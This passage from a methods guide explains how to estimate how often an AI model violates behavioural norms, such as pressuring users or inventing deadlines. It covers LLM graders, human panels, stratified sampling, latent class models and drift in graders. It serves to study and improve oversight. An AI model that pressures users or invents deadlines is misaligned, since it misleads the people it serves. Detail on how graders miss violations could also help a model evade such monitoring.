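A small audit of this kind is enough when violations are common. Caldwell and colleagues' expert audited 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts from the hacking tasks, confirming 36 of the flags and finding no missed violations. If those transcripts were drawn at random, applying the same calculation and adding the 227 violations proved by the script puts the share of runs with a violation between about 29% and 39%. Even with no violations found in the 50 unflagged transcripts, up to about 7% of unflagged runs could still contain one. That bound is useful when a third of runs contain violations, but it would be useless for the norm against pressure.

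### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts from the model's average and corrects it by the average error that people measure on a random sample:

θ̂ = p̂ + (1/m) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ).

Here p̂ is the share of conversations that the model flags, m is the number that the panel also reads, and yⱼ and ŷⱼ are the panel's and the model's verdicts on conversation j, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the model flags 0.59% of the month's conversations, and in the sample it flags 0.49 percentage points more than the panel does, the estimate is 0.10%. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the gap between model and panel in a random sample equals, on average, the model's error over the whole month.

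Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance. In the notation used earlier, where s is the model's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, it is

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + [f(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ − (p − θ)²] / m.

The first term is the sampling error in the model's average over n conversations, and it disappears if the model grades every conversation in the month. The first two terms in the square brackets add up to the share of conversations on which the model and the panel disagree. The third term subtracts the square of the average error.

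When violations are rare, this estimate can be worse than ignoring the model. In the running example, the model disagrees with the panel on 5,095 conversations, with 4,995 false flags and 100 missed violations. The month has only 1,000 violations, so the model makes about five errors for every violation. With 3,600 random panel readings, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.05 using the panel's readings alone, and about one estimate in five would be negative. Roughly, the method helps only if the model disagrees with the panel on fewer conversations than there are violations.

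The usual solution is to give the model less weight:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂ − ŷ̄),

where ȳ is the share of violations in the panel's sample, ŷ̄ is the share that the model flags in the same sample, and λ is a weight. If the sample happens to contain fewer flags than the month as a whole, the formula adjusts the panel's rate upward. With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the panel's rate alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, a paper about automatic metrics, points out that a suitable λ can keep the variance from exceeding that of the human sample alone, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) puts it in its account of the method.

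If the model grades the whole month, the best λ for yes-or-no grades is the violation rate among flagged conversations minus the rate among unflagged ones. Here that is about 0.15, so the auditor should mostly ignore the model's average. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the method reduces the number of human labels needed by about R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the model explains. R² is only 14% in the running example, but it would be 85% with the same error rates and a violation rate of 30%.

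The table compares the methods when the panel grades 3,600 conversations and the model grades every conversation. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the large-sample formulas.

| Method | True rate 0.1% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction, random calibration sample | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Panel's random sample alone | 0.053 | 0.76 |
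| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.049 | 0.30 |
| Two-stage design, best division | 0.020 | 0.29 |

When the violation rate is 30%, every method that uses the model is far better than the panel alone, and the choice among them hardly matters. At 0.1%, only the two-stage design is much better than the panel alone. It is as precise as a random sample of about 24,600 conversations.

The methods in the last two rows are closely related. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no grades, the best-weighted version is equivalent in large samples to estimating the violation rate separately among flagged and unflagged cases and combining the two estimates. The two-stage design does the same, but its panel reads 600 flagged conversations, whereas a random sample of 3,600 contains only about 21.

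### Compared with correcting for error rates

Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen estimator can use the same data, but they place different requirements on the calibration sample. Prediction-powered inference applies the model's average error in that sample to the whole month, so the panel's cases must be a random sample of the month or be weighted to represent it. The Rogan–Gladen estimator applies only the two error rates, so its calibration cases can contain any share of violations.

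Suppose half the calibration sample consists of violations. The model misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so the share it flags is on average 4.75 percentage points lower than the share the panel flags. Adding that difference to the apparent rate of 0.59% gives 5.3%, more than 50 times the true rate of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues found this bias in their simulations. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would still give 0.1% on average if the model's error rates were the same in the calibration sample as in the data being measured.

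When the panel grades a random sample from the month, prediction-powered inference is the better choice. Chen and colleagues prove that even its unweighted version has a lower large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, unless the model makes no errors. Prediction-powered inference also doesn't require constant error rates. If an update to the assistant makes the model flag more harmless conversations, the panel's sample will include some of the extra false flags.

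The Rogan–Gladen estimator can be more precise than the two-stage design in the table only if the auditor has far more calibration data than the panel could produce in a month. Matching that design's precision would require about 150,000 known non-violations and a good estimate of sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues' simulations support their ranking of the methods, but only for common outcomes. Each simulation had 2,000 cases, a true rate between 10% and 90%, and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. The model graders had a sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 80%. The best-weighted version typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the unweighted one. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best. At a true rate of 0.1%, 200 human labels would include a violation less than a fifth of the time, so the simulations don't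 show how well the intervals would work at that rate.

The same is true of their test on real data, in which people chose between answers from Claude Opus 4 and one of three other models. The true win rates were close to 50%. With a tenth of the human choices as calibration data, the best-weighted 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

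Maximum likelihood can also estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, by finding the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. Chen and colleagues find this as precise as the best-weighted method in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds constraints on these values. For rare violations, the constraint on the false positive rate would have to be very tight to help.

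### Intervals that fail when violations are scarce

Most published intervals for these methods rely on the normal approximation, which is as unreliable here as for simpler samples. In the two-stage example, a normal 95% interval that combines the standard errors of the two samples covers the true rate only about 83% of the time, and when it misses, it is nearly always too low. Adding the exact limits, as in the five steps above, avoids this problem.

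*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger failure on real data. Its method draws one case at a time for human labelling, favouring cases where the model is unsure, and retrains the model after every label. It then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. One of the eight data sets contained 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. The smallest budget was 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560 labels. Both figures are close to those in the running example.

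At that budget, the nominal 95% intervals from their method covered the true rate 65% of the time. Intervals from two related methods that also used the model to guide sampling covered it 82% and 63% of the time. Those from uniform sampling covered it 92% of the time, with or without the model's predictions, although the samples contained only about 5.6 frauds on average.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's confident mistakes made the intervals less reliable. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so they could have a low chance of selection. Including one of these frauds in a sample raises both the estimate and its calculated error, so a sample that misses them all gives a low estimate with a narrow interval. All three methods drew half their cases without regard to the model's uncertainty, so every transaction could be selected, but the intervals were still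 unreliable.

On the other seven data sets, coverage was close to 95%, but the more elaborate method gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling on two of them. It was also less precise than ordinary prediction-powered inference on three. On those three, retraining tended to make the model's predictions worse, and the method did better when the researchers left the model unchanged.

Wu and colleagues left the fraud data out of their efficiency comparisons because a narrow interval means little when intervals miss the true value this often. An auditor has the same reason to distrust a narrow interval from a sample with five violations.

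### Dividing the panel's readings

The auditor can also use the square-root rule from stratified sampling to divide a fixed budget of human readings. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive a version for model grades that gives more human labels to groups where the model's errors vary more. Multiplying each group's size by √(g(1 − g)), where g is its violation rate, gives about 2,120 for the flagged conversations and 9,970 for the unflagged ones. The flagged conversations should therefore get 17.5% of the readings, or about 630 out of 3,600, which is close to the 600 in the example.

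The next table shows the results of other divisions if the panel confirmed 15% of the sampled flags and found no violations among the unflagged conversations. The error allowances are unchanged.

| Flagged read | Unflagged read | Most violations the model could have missed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 0 | No useful limit | At least 0.08% |
| 3,000 | 600 | 6,090 | 0.08% to 0.71% |
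| 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,040 | 0.08% to 0.30% |
| 600 | 3,000 | 1,220 | 0.07% to 0.23% |
| 300 | 3,300 | 1,110 | 0.07% to 0.23% |

Reading more flags soon stops helping. After 600 have been read, the uncertainty about the flags is under 200 violations in either direction, already small compared with the 1,220 violations the model might have missed.

The rule depends on the violation rate among unflagged conversations, which the auditor doesn't know. Guessing too high is much safer than guessing too low. If the auditor expects 300 missed violations when there are 100, about 390 readings go to flags and the estimate is almost as precise as with a correct guess. If the auditor expects only five, nearly half the readings go to flags, and a sample with no violations leaves an upper limit of about 0.30%. For a grader like this one, a simple rule is to use one reading in six on flags and the rest on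 unflagged conversations.

Trusting the model's own confidence is a common way to underestimate how many human labels a group of answers needs. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems, using 1,000 answers from each that people had already checked against the cited evidence. Allocating human labels by the model's predicted uncertainty cut the mean squared error by up to 49.5% for some systems and raised it by up to 71.7% for others. In the worst case, the model was almost certain that the highest-scoring answers had support, so those answers got five human labels instead of 25, although people had found support for only 77% of them.

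A pilot sample is an alternative, but 300 unflagged conversations would contain no violation 97% of the time. Reusing the pilot's labels can also bias the final estimate. When Liu and colleagues used a pilot to set the division and pooled all the labels, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, even though the outcomes weren't rare.

If the model gives a score as well as a yes or no, the auditor can divide cases into more than two groups. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine such groups with prediction-powered corrections and report considerably better estimates than from the basic method. Liu and colleagues find that most of the improvement comes from the grouping. After they divided cases into ten score groups, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean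 squared error by only another 1% to 5%. If the model gives only a yes or no, a correction within each group adds nothing, because every case in the group has the same model grade.

They recommend starting with samples proportional to each group's size. This makes sense for their data, but here it would assign only 21 of the 3,600 readings to the flags and lose nearly all the benefit of the two-stage design.

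Using more groups can make the estimate more precise but raise the upper limit on missed violations. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed violations are among the 20,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Treating these as a third group and applying the square-root rule would lower the standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.013 points. But the panel would read only about 2,040 of the remaining 974,000 conversations, and even if it found no violations, the upper limit for that group would be about 1,760. An auditor who mainly needs an upper limit should keep most of the panel's readings for the conversations that look harmless.

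## What can be concluded when no grader is known to be right

So far, the auditor could rely on the panel because its majority defines the norm against pressure. But a panel can't define the answer to every question. Suppose the developer asks how often the assistant tells a user about a deadline that doesn't exist. A violation is now any conversation with an invented deadline, whether or not any grader recognises it. If nobody kept records of the fares and offers involved, the panel's five graders have to guess from the conversation, just as the model graders do, and they could all be wrong about the same conversations.

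### Why the same flags fit many rates

The second model grader again flags 0.59% of the month's conversations, but the auditor doesn't know its error rates for this question. Any of the four rows of the table would produce that apparent rate.

| True violation rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 0.59% |
| 0.10% | 90% | 0.50% |
| 0.59% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.18% | 50% | 0% |

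A harsh grader flags as many conversations in a month with no invented deadlines as a lenient grader does in a month with 11,800. Reading more conversations can't tell us which of these happened, because the grader has already read them all.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that the verdicts of any number of model graders are consistent with every violation rate from 0% to 100%, unless the auditor assumes something about the graders' errors. For example, the graders might all react to urgent wording that is equally common in real and invented deadlines. The pattern of votes would then be the same for both, so it couldn't be used to estimate how many were invented. Assuming that invented deadlines attract at least as many flags as real ones doesn't help, because they could still attract equally many. Without stronger assumptions, a method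 that always gives an interval, and whose interval contains the true rate 95% of the time, would have to give "0% to 100%" at least 90% of the time.

Verdicts alone can prove that graders make mistakes, but not that they are right, since graders who always agree could all be wrong. If two graders give opposite verdicts on 2,000 conversations, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one grader has made 1,000 or more mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses logical constraints to find every set of error rates compatible with the graders' verdicts, including sets with correlated errors.

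### Counting unknowns

Latent class models allow stronger conclusions by assuming that graders' errors are independent. They treat the truth about each conversation as a hidden ("latent") yes or no. Independence here means that once we know whether the deadline was invented, one grader's verdict gives no further information about another's.

Two graders can produce four patterns of votes: both flag, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of the four patterns add up to 100%, so the auditor observes three separate numbers. There are five unknowns, namely the violation rate and each grader's sensitivity and false positive rate. A third grader raises the number of patterns to eight, which gives seven numbers for seven unknowns. One of the seven equations is

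share flagged by all three = θs₁s₂s₃ + (1 − θ)f₁f₂f₃.

A second population can replace the third grader if its violation rate is different and the graders' error rates are the same there.

| Design | Numbers observed | Unknowns if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two graders, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three graders, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two graders, two populations | 6 | 6 |
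| Five graders, one population | 31 | 11 |

Even with enough equations, there are two solutions. A violation rate of 0.1% with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5% fits the data exactly as well as a violation rate of 99.9% with a sensitivity of 0.5% and a false positive rate of 90%. The auditor can rule out the second solution by assuming that graders are more likely to flag a violation than a non-violation.

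The estimated violation rate depends mainly on the assumption that graders' errors are independent. If three graders' errors can be correlated in any way, describing their votes takes seven numbers for violations and seven more for harmless conversations. With the violation rate, that makes 15 unknowns against seven observed numbers, and each additional grader widens the gap.

### The Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter models

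Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In one example, they applied the method to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The procedure for the invented deadlines would be as follows.

1. Give each conversation a provisional probability of being a violation, such as the share of graders who flagged it.
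2. Treat those probabilities as if they were true, and calculate the violation rate and each grader's error rates from them.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each conversation's probability with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If the violation rate is 0.1% and three graders each have 80% sensitivity and a 0.2% false positive rate, step 3 gives a 97% probability of violation for a conversation with two flags and 1.6% for a conversation with one. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is sure only to find the rates that best fit the data under the model.

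Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied such a model to three radiologists who had looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model put the prevalence at 5.4%, compared with 4.5% by majority vote, and gave the second radiologist the highest rates of both false positives and false negatives. They note that the results would also fit if the first and third radiologists tended to make the same errors, which would make the second look worse than he was. Estimating the model's seven unknowns uses all the information in the three radiologists' readings, so none is left to test which explanation is right.

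Hui and Walter introduced the two-population design in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district, with an estimated prevalence of 2.7%, and a sanatorium, with an estimated prevalence of 72%. Using their model, they estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

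The agreement is good, but it checks only the missed infections. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in their example are skin tests. If something other than tuberculosis made some healthy people react to both, the model could count them as infected, and the confirmed patients couldn't reveal the error.

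An auditor might use sales conversations and coding conversations as the two populations. The violation rates would surely differ, but the false positive rates probably would too, because sales conversations contain more real deadlines that sound invented. If the violation rates were equal, the method would fail because the second population would add no information.

### When agreement is a shared mistake

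If errors are independent, two graders flag the same conversation more often than chance by

θ(1 − θ)(s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂).

This formula assumes that graders agree more often than chance only because their grades depend on the truth. If they also agree for another reason, a latent class model wrongly attributes that agreement to the truth.

Suppose the month contains 1,000 invented deadlines and 2,000 honest warnings that sound invented. Each grader flags 80% of each group and 0.2% of the remaining 997,000 conversations, and the graders' votes are independent within each of the three groups. The votes don't distinguish the invented deadlines from the honest warnings, so the latent class model combines them into one class of 3,000 conversations. It estimates a violation rate of 0.3%, three times the true rate, and gives each grader a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%.

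The model fits these votes perfectly, so a goodness-of-fit test would show no problem. With 50 graders, the model would fit equally well and the estimate would still be 0.3%.

Shared misses have the opposite effect. If there are no misleading honest warnings, but 400 of the 1,000 invented deadlines are so plausible that graders flag them no more often than harmless conversations, the model estimates a rate of 0.06%. It also estimates a sensitivity of 80%, although each grader catches only 48% of the violations.

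The earlier panel experiments showed that model graders often make correlated errors. On four sets of questions in Kohli's data, the Dawid–Skene model's accuracy ranged from 1.3 percentage points below that of a simple majority vote to 0.8 points above it. Weighting nine votes differently cannot recover a correct answer that received none of them.

A grader can also make the same mistake as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. If the assistant invents a sale that ends on Friday because its training data contained last year's sale, a grader with similar training data may mark the deadline as real.

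### Too few violations to fit the model

Even if the graders' errors are independent, the estimates are unstable when violations are rare. Suppose the three graders described above, with 80% sensitivity and a 0.2% false positive rate, judge 3,000 random conversations. On average, about 18 conversations get one flag and about three get two or more. The estimated sensitivities depend almost entirely on those three conversations.

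In about one sample in 15, no conversation gets more than one flag. The flags in such a sample might all be mistakes and the violation rate zero. But the rate could also be 4%, with each grader catching only one violation in 20. That would produce about 16 lone flags, and about 40% of the time no conversation would get two flags.

The problem persists in much larger samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which helped plan a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, simulated the Hui–Walter method on 50,000 samples from two populations. The method could estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points and a specificity of 99.9% to within about 0.4 percentage points. The latter error is four times the violation rate in the running example.

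If three models read the whole month, about 900 conversations get two or more flags, and chance affects the estimate much less, but shared mistakes affect it just as much. One misleading honest warning in every 1,000 conversations would double the estimated rate.

### What defenders of these models reply

Latent class models are standard in some fields. The World Organisation for Animal Health (OIE) recommends them in its procedures for validating tests, according to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*. Defenders of these models point out that the alternative is often to treat an imperfect test as perfect. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation of five tests on 500 people, half of them infected. An analysis that treated one test as perfect, although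 it missed about a third of infections, underestimated the specificity of the other four by at least 10%.

Analysts can also relax the independence assumption. Keddie and colleagues model each person as having a hidden trait that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on several related tests. For deadlines, this trait might be how suspicious the wording sounds. In their simulations, allowing for dependence made the estimates only slightly less precise, while wrongly assuming independence biased them. They therefore recommend allowing for dependence even when analysts aren't sure it exists.

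However, each dependence term is another unknown to estimate from the same data. Four graders supply 15 numbers for the nine unknowns already in the model, which leaves room for at most six dependence terms. There are 12 possible terms, because each of the six pairs of graders could share errors on violations, on harmless conversations or on both. The auditor therefore has to decide which to include.

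The votes are a poor guide to that choice. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which had correlated results among infected people. Three common checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The independence model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the correlated tests by about nine percentage points and tended to underestimate prevalence.

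A later study, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), found that adding the right dependence terms substantially improved the estimates. Including a term for every pair of tests, with priors that pull unneeded terms towards zero, gave reasonable estimates when test results were correlated only among infected people, but the fitting often failed for more complex patterns. All these simulations used common conditions, with prevalences of about 20% or more.

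With more than three tests, analysts can check whether adding correlation terms improves the fit. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* reports no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its genetic tests, which is reassuring for laboratory methods that work differently from one another. The same check wouldn't have helped with the 2,000 honest warnings, because the independence model already fits those votes perfectly. A model that assumed a group of harmless conversations that all the graders misjudge could fit just as well and give the correct rate of 0.1%, and the votes can't show which model is right.

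Another remedy is to put an informative prior on the error rates, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. In the earlier correction, assuming a false positive rate of 0.4% instead of 0.5% doubled the second grader's estimated violation rate, and both rates fit the flags equally well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for judges that favour long or neatly formatted answers, where the corrected score is "selected by the prior, not recovered from data". Assuming in the prior that quality was unrelated to length or formatting improved the paper's results on one benchmark and made them worse on two others.

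### Reporting every rate that fits

An auditor who can't estimate the error rates may still be able to say how high or low they could plausibly be. The auditor can then report every violation rate compatible with those limits, an approach that econometricians call partial identification. If the sensitivity is at least s_min and the false positive rate is at most f_max, the violation rate lies between

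max{0, (p − f_max) / (1 − f_max)} and p / s_min,

where p is the apparent rate. The upper limit assumes that every flag is correct and that the grader misses as many violations as the auditor considers plausible. The lower limit assumes that the grader misses nothing and raises as many false flags as is plausible.

Suppose the auditor believes that the second grader's sensitivity is between 50% and 100% and its false positive rate is between 0 and 0.6%. With an apparent rate of 0.59%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.18%, and nothing in the data makes the middle of this range more likely than its ends. The grader has read every conversation, so there is no sampling error to reduce, and the range is not a confidence interval.

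These limits don't require graders' errors to be independent, since each limit uses only one grader's overall error rates. With several graders, the auditor can calculate a range for each and keep only the rates that fall in every range. If there are none, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, suppose one grader flags 0.28% of conversations and is assumed to have a sensitivity of at least 80%, so the rate is at most 0.35%. If a second grader's false positive rate were assumed to be at most 0.2%, and its flags would then imply a rate of at least 0.39%, the two assumptions couldn't both be true.

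Chen and colleagues tested this approach on 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. Three language models had labelled the same responses. Using each model's measured error rates as limits, the researchers calculated that between 50% and 71% of the responses were toxic. Allowing for uncertainty in those error rates widened the range to 47% to 74%. When they kept only the number of flags for each response, and not which model had raised them, the original range of 50% to 71% widened to 35% to 73%. An auditor should therefore store each grader's verdicts separately.

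The auditor also has to choose carefully which quantities to limit, because some limits build in a minimum violation rate. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, criticises an earlier COVID-19 study for assuming that 60% to 90% of negative test results were correct. This implies that at least 10% of the people tested were infected, even if every test was negative. Similarly, an auditor who assumed that at least one unflagged conversation in 1,000 contained an invented deadline would have set a minimum rate of about 0.1% before looking at any flags. Limits on sensitivity and the false positive rate don't build in a minimum.

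### Evidence that narrows the range

The next table shows how much three kinds of evidence could narrow the range of 0 to 1.18%. Each limit estimated from a sample is a one-sided 95% bound, and sensitivity is at least 50% unless the evidence raises that minimum.

| Evidence | Range for the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Stated limits only | 0% to 1.18% |
| The grader catches 180 of 200 planted violations | 0% to 0.69% |
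| An expert investigates 500 random flags and confirms 75 | 0.07% to 0.21% |
| The grader flags 500 of 100,000 conversations in which every deadline is real | 0.05% to 0.25% |
| Planted violations and investigated flags together | 0.07% to 0.12% |

Planted violations are useful because the auditor invented the deadlines and so knows the truth without asking a grader. They raise the minimum sensitivity to about 86%, which reduces the upper limit on the violation rate. They can't raise the lower limit, since all the flags on real conversations might still be false. If the planted deadlines are easier to recognise than natural ones, the new upper limit is too low.

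The expert has to find new evidence, such as an archived price list or a reply from the airline, because another opinion based on the same conversation could repeat the graders' mistake. If the expert may have been wrong about up to 25 of the 500 flags, between 50 and 100 of them could be correct. Even before allowing for sampling error, the range is then 0.06% to 0.24%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) gives a general method for working with a fallible reference. It shows that treating the possible values of sensitivity and specificity as unrelated makes the range wider than necessary, because the same reference mistakes affect both.

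The second population could be a trial in which the assistant can mention only deadlines from a verified timetable. Every flag for an invented deadline would then be false, so the flag rate would equal the false positive rate. Hui and Walter used a related shortcut on their tuberculosis data, treating the standard skin test as error-free and estimating the new test's false positive rate in the school district, where few people were infected. They got 1.7%, compared with 1.6% from their full model.

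The method assumes that the false positive rate is the same in both populations. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of the trial conversations but 0.6% of harmless ones in ordinary use, false flags alone could account for the month's apparent rate, and the lower limit should be zero. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts being judged, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. The paper recommends correcting a rate only when the calibration data cover the cases being judged and the judge is informative, and reporting a range otherwise.

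## Detecting and handling changes in the graders

A grader's error rates can also change from one month to the next. In June, the running example's first model grader catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless conversations, so it flags 0.28% of all conversations that month. Suppose its provider updates it in July and it then wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless conversations. The apparent rate rises to 0.48%, although the assistant behaves as before. An auditor who corrected July's figure with June's error rates would report about 3,500 violations instead of 1,000.

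### Four changes that look alike in a trend

The apparent rate would rise just as much if the assistant had really become pushier, breaking the norm in 0.35% of conversations. It could also rise because people used the assistant differently. Suppose sales conversations make up 5% of June's total, and the grader flags 4% of them but only 0.084% of the rest. If their share doubles to 10% in July, the apparent rate again rises from 0.28% to 0.48%, even though it stays the same within each type of conversation. Finally, the developer may have revised the norm, for instance by adding exemplars in which repeated reminders count as pressure.

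| What changed | How the auditor can test for it |
|---|---|
| The assistant's behaviour | Have the old and new assistants answer the same messages, and have the same graders judge both sets of replies, shuffled together |
| The cases | Compare rates within each type of conversation, or weight July's types to match June's mix |
| A grader | Have the July grader judge June's conversations |
| The norm | Have the panel judge the same conversations under the old and new exemplars |

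Checking the grader first makes sense because the other tests rely on it. Suppose June's grader flags 0.28% of June's conversations, July's grader flags 0.40% of the same conversations, and July's grader flags 0.48% of July's. The change in the grader then accounts for 0.12 percentage points of the 0.20-point rise, and changes in the assistant or the cases account for the other 0.08.

Regrading old conversations doesn't show whether a grader has drifted or is following a revised norm, because the verdicts change in both cases. To tell which happened, the auditor needs dated copies of the exemplars, the instructions and the panel's rulings, and a record of which model version gave each verdict.

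### Concepts that widen as examples become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on the tendency to widen a category as examples of it become rarer. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range for the first 200 trials. That share then fell in steps to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the others. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the others judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200.

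The change affected dots in the middle of the range, and the students still agreed about the clearly blue and clearly purple ones. Warning the students that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the change. Neither did asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent, although the estimated effect was about 30% smaller with the bonus. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

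The last experiment is the closest to grading a norm. Participants acted as ethics reviewers and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Later evidence is mixed. Devine and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect when 419 young women judged whether computer-generated bodies were overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women called more of the ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology studies, repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. It blames the design, which rarely showed the bodies that people found ambiguous, and doesn't regard the result as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

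The original experiment used the same design and estimated an effect of 3.85 on the study's statistical scale, while the replication's 95% interval ran from −0.38 to 1.43. Low power alone wouldn't usually produce so large a gap, so that explanation seems incomplete. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* calls for collaborators to replicate Levari and colleagues' own experiments.

In an audit, the largest fall in prevalence may come on the graders' first day. Half of the 20 exemplars used to test them are violations, but only one in 1,000 of the month's conversations is. Changing the sampling design could also lower the prevalence graders see. The two-stage sample of 3,600 conversations contained 90 violations, while a random sample of the same size would contain three or four. If the panel read a two-stage sample in June and a random one in July, its idea of pressure might widen. None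 of these experiments lowered prevalence below 6%, so how much it would widen is unknown, but keeping the share of violations similar from month to month is an easy precaution.

### Criteria that change during the grading

Graders may also change their criteria because of what they read, which researchers call criteria drift. The 60 exemplars can't cover everything, so the panel will eventually meet something new, such as an assistant that keeps mentioning how disappointed a user's family would be. Once the graders decide that this is pressure, they will probably judge later conversations the same way, but they may already have passed similar ones as harmless.

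This kind of drift can be an improvement, since the graders now understand the norm better, but it still spoils the estimate. In the earlier example, a slightly broader reading of pressure raised the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the panel switches halfway through its sample, the estimate averages 0.2%, which isn't the rate on either reading.

If the panel reads the conversations in date order, the assistant will also seem to become three times as pushy in the middle of the month. Shuffling the conversations prevents this false trend but leaves the average wrong. The auditor should therefore log each new ruling with its date and have the panel reread the conversations it read before the ruling. If there are too many, the panel can reread a random sample, or those that a text search suggests the ruling might affect.

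### What a new version does to a model grader

Models change when their providers update them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three openly available models on research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions. They describe a grader's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) is the grader's assessment of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is its general leniency, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. An update can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different repair.

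| Change | What happens to the scores | Repair | Equivalent for the norm against pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (b) | All scores move together and the order stays the same | Calibrate the new scores against the old ones | The grader flags more or fewer conversations, but considers the same ones worst |
| Order (w) | Cases trade places | Rescore the old cases, or keep the old version | The grader flags different conversations, perhaps just as many |
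| Resolution (g) | Most cases get the same score | Don't use the new version | The grader hardly distinguishes violations from harmless conversations |

Each of the three updates mainly changed the scores in a different way. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, both on 48 anchors (the fixed cases that Zhang and Yang used to compare versions) and on 220 other proposals. Gemma 4 was more lenient than Gemma 3 on strong proposals and stricter on weak ones, so no single adjustment could convert the old scores into the new. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the other proposals, where the interval included zero.

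The third update, to Mistral Small 3.2, made the grader give 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so the failure was in turning assessments into scores. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model didn't have this problem when it reviewed code.

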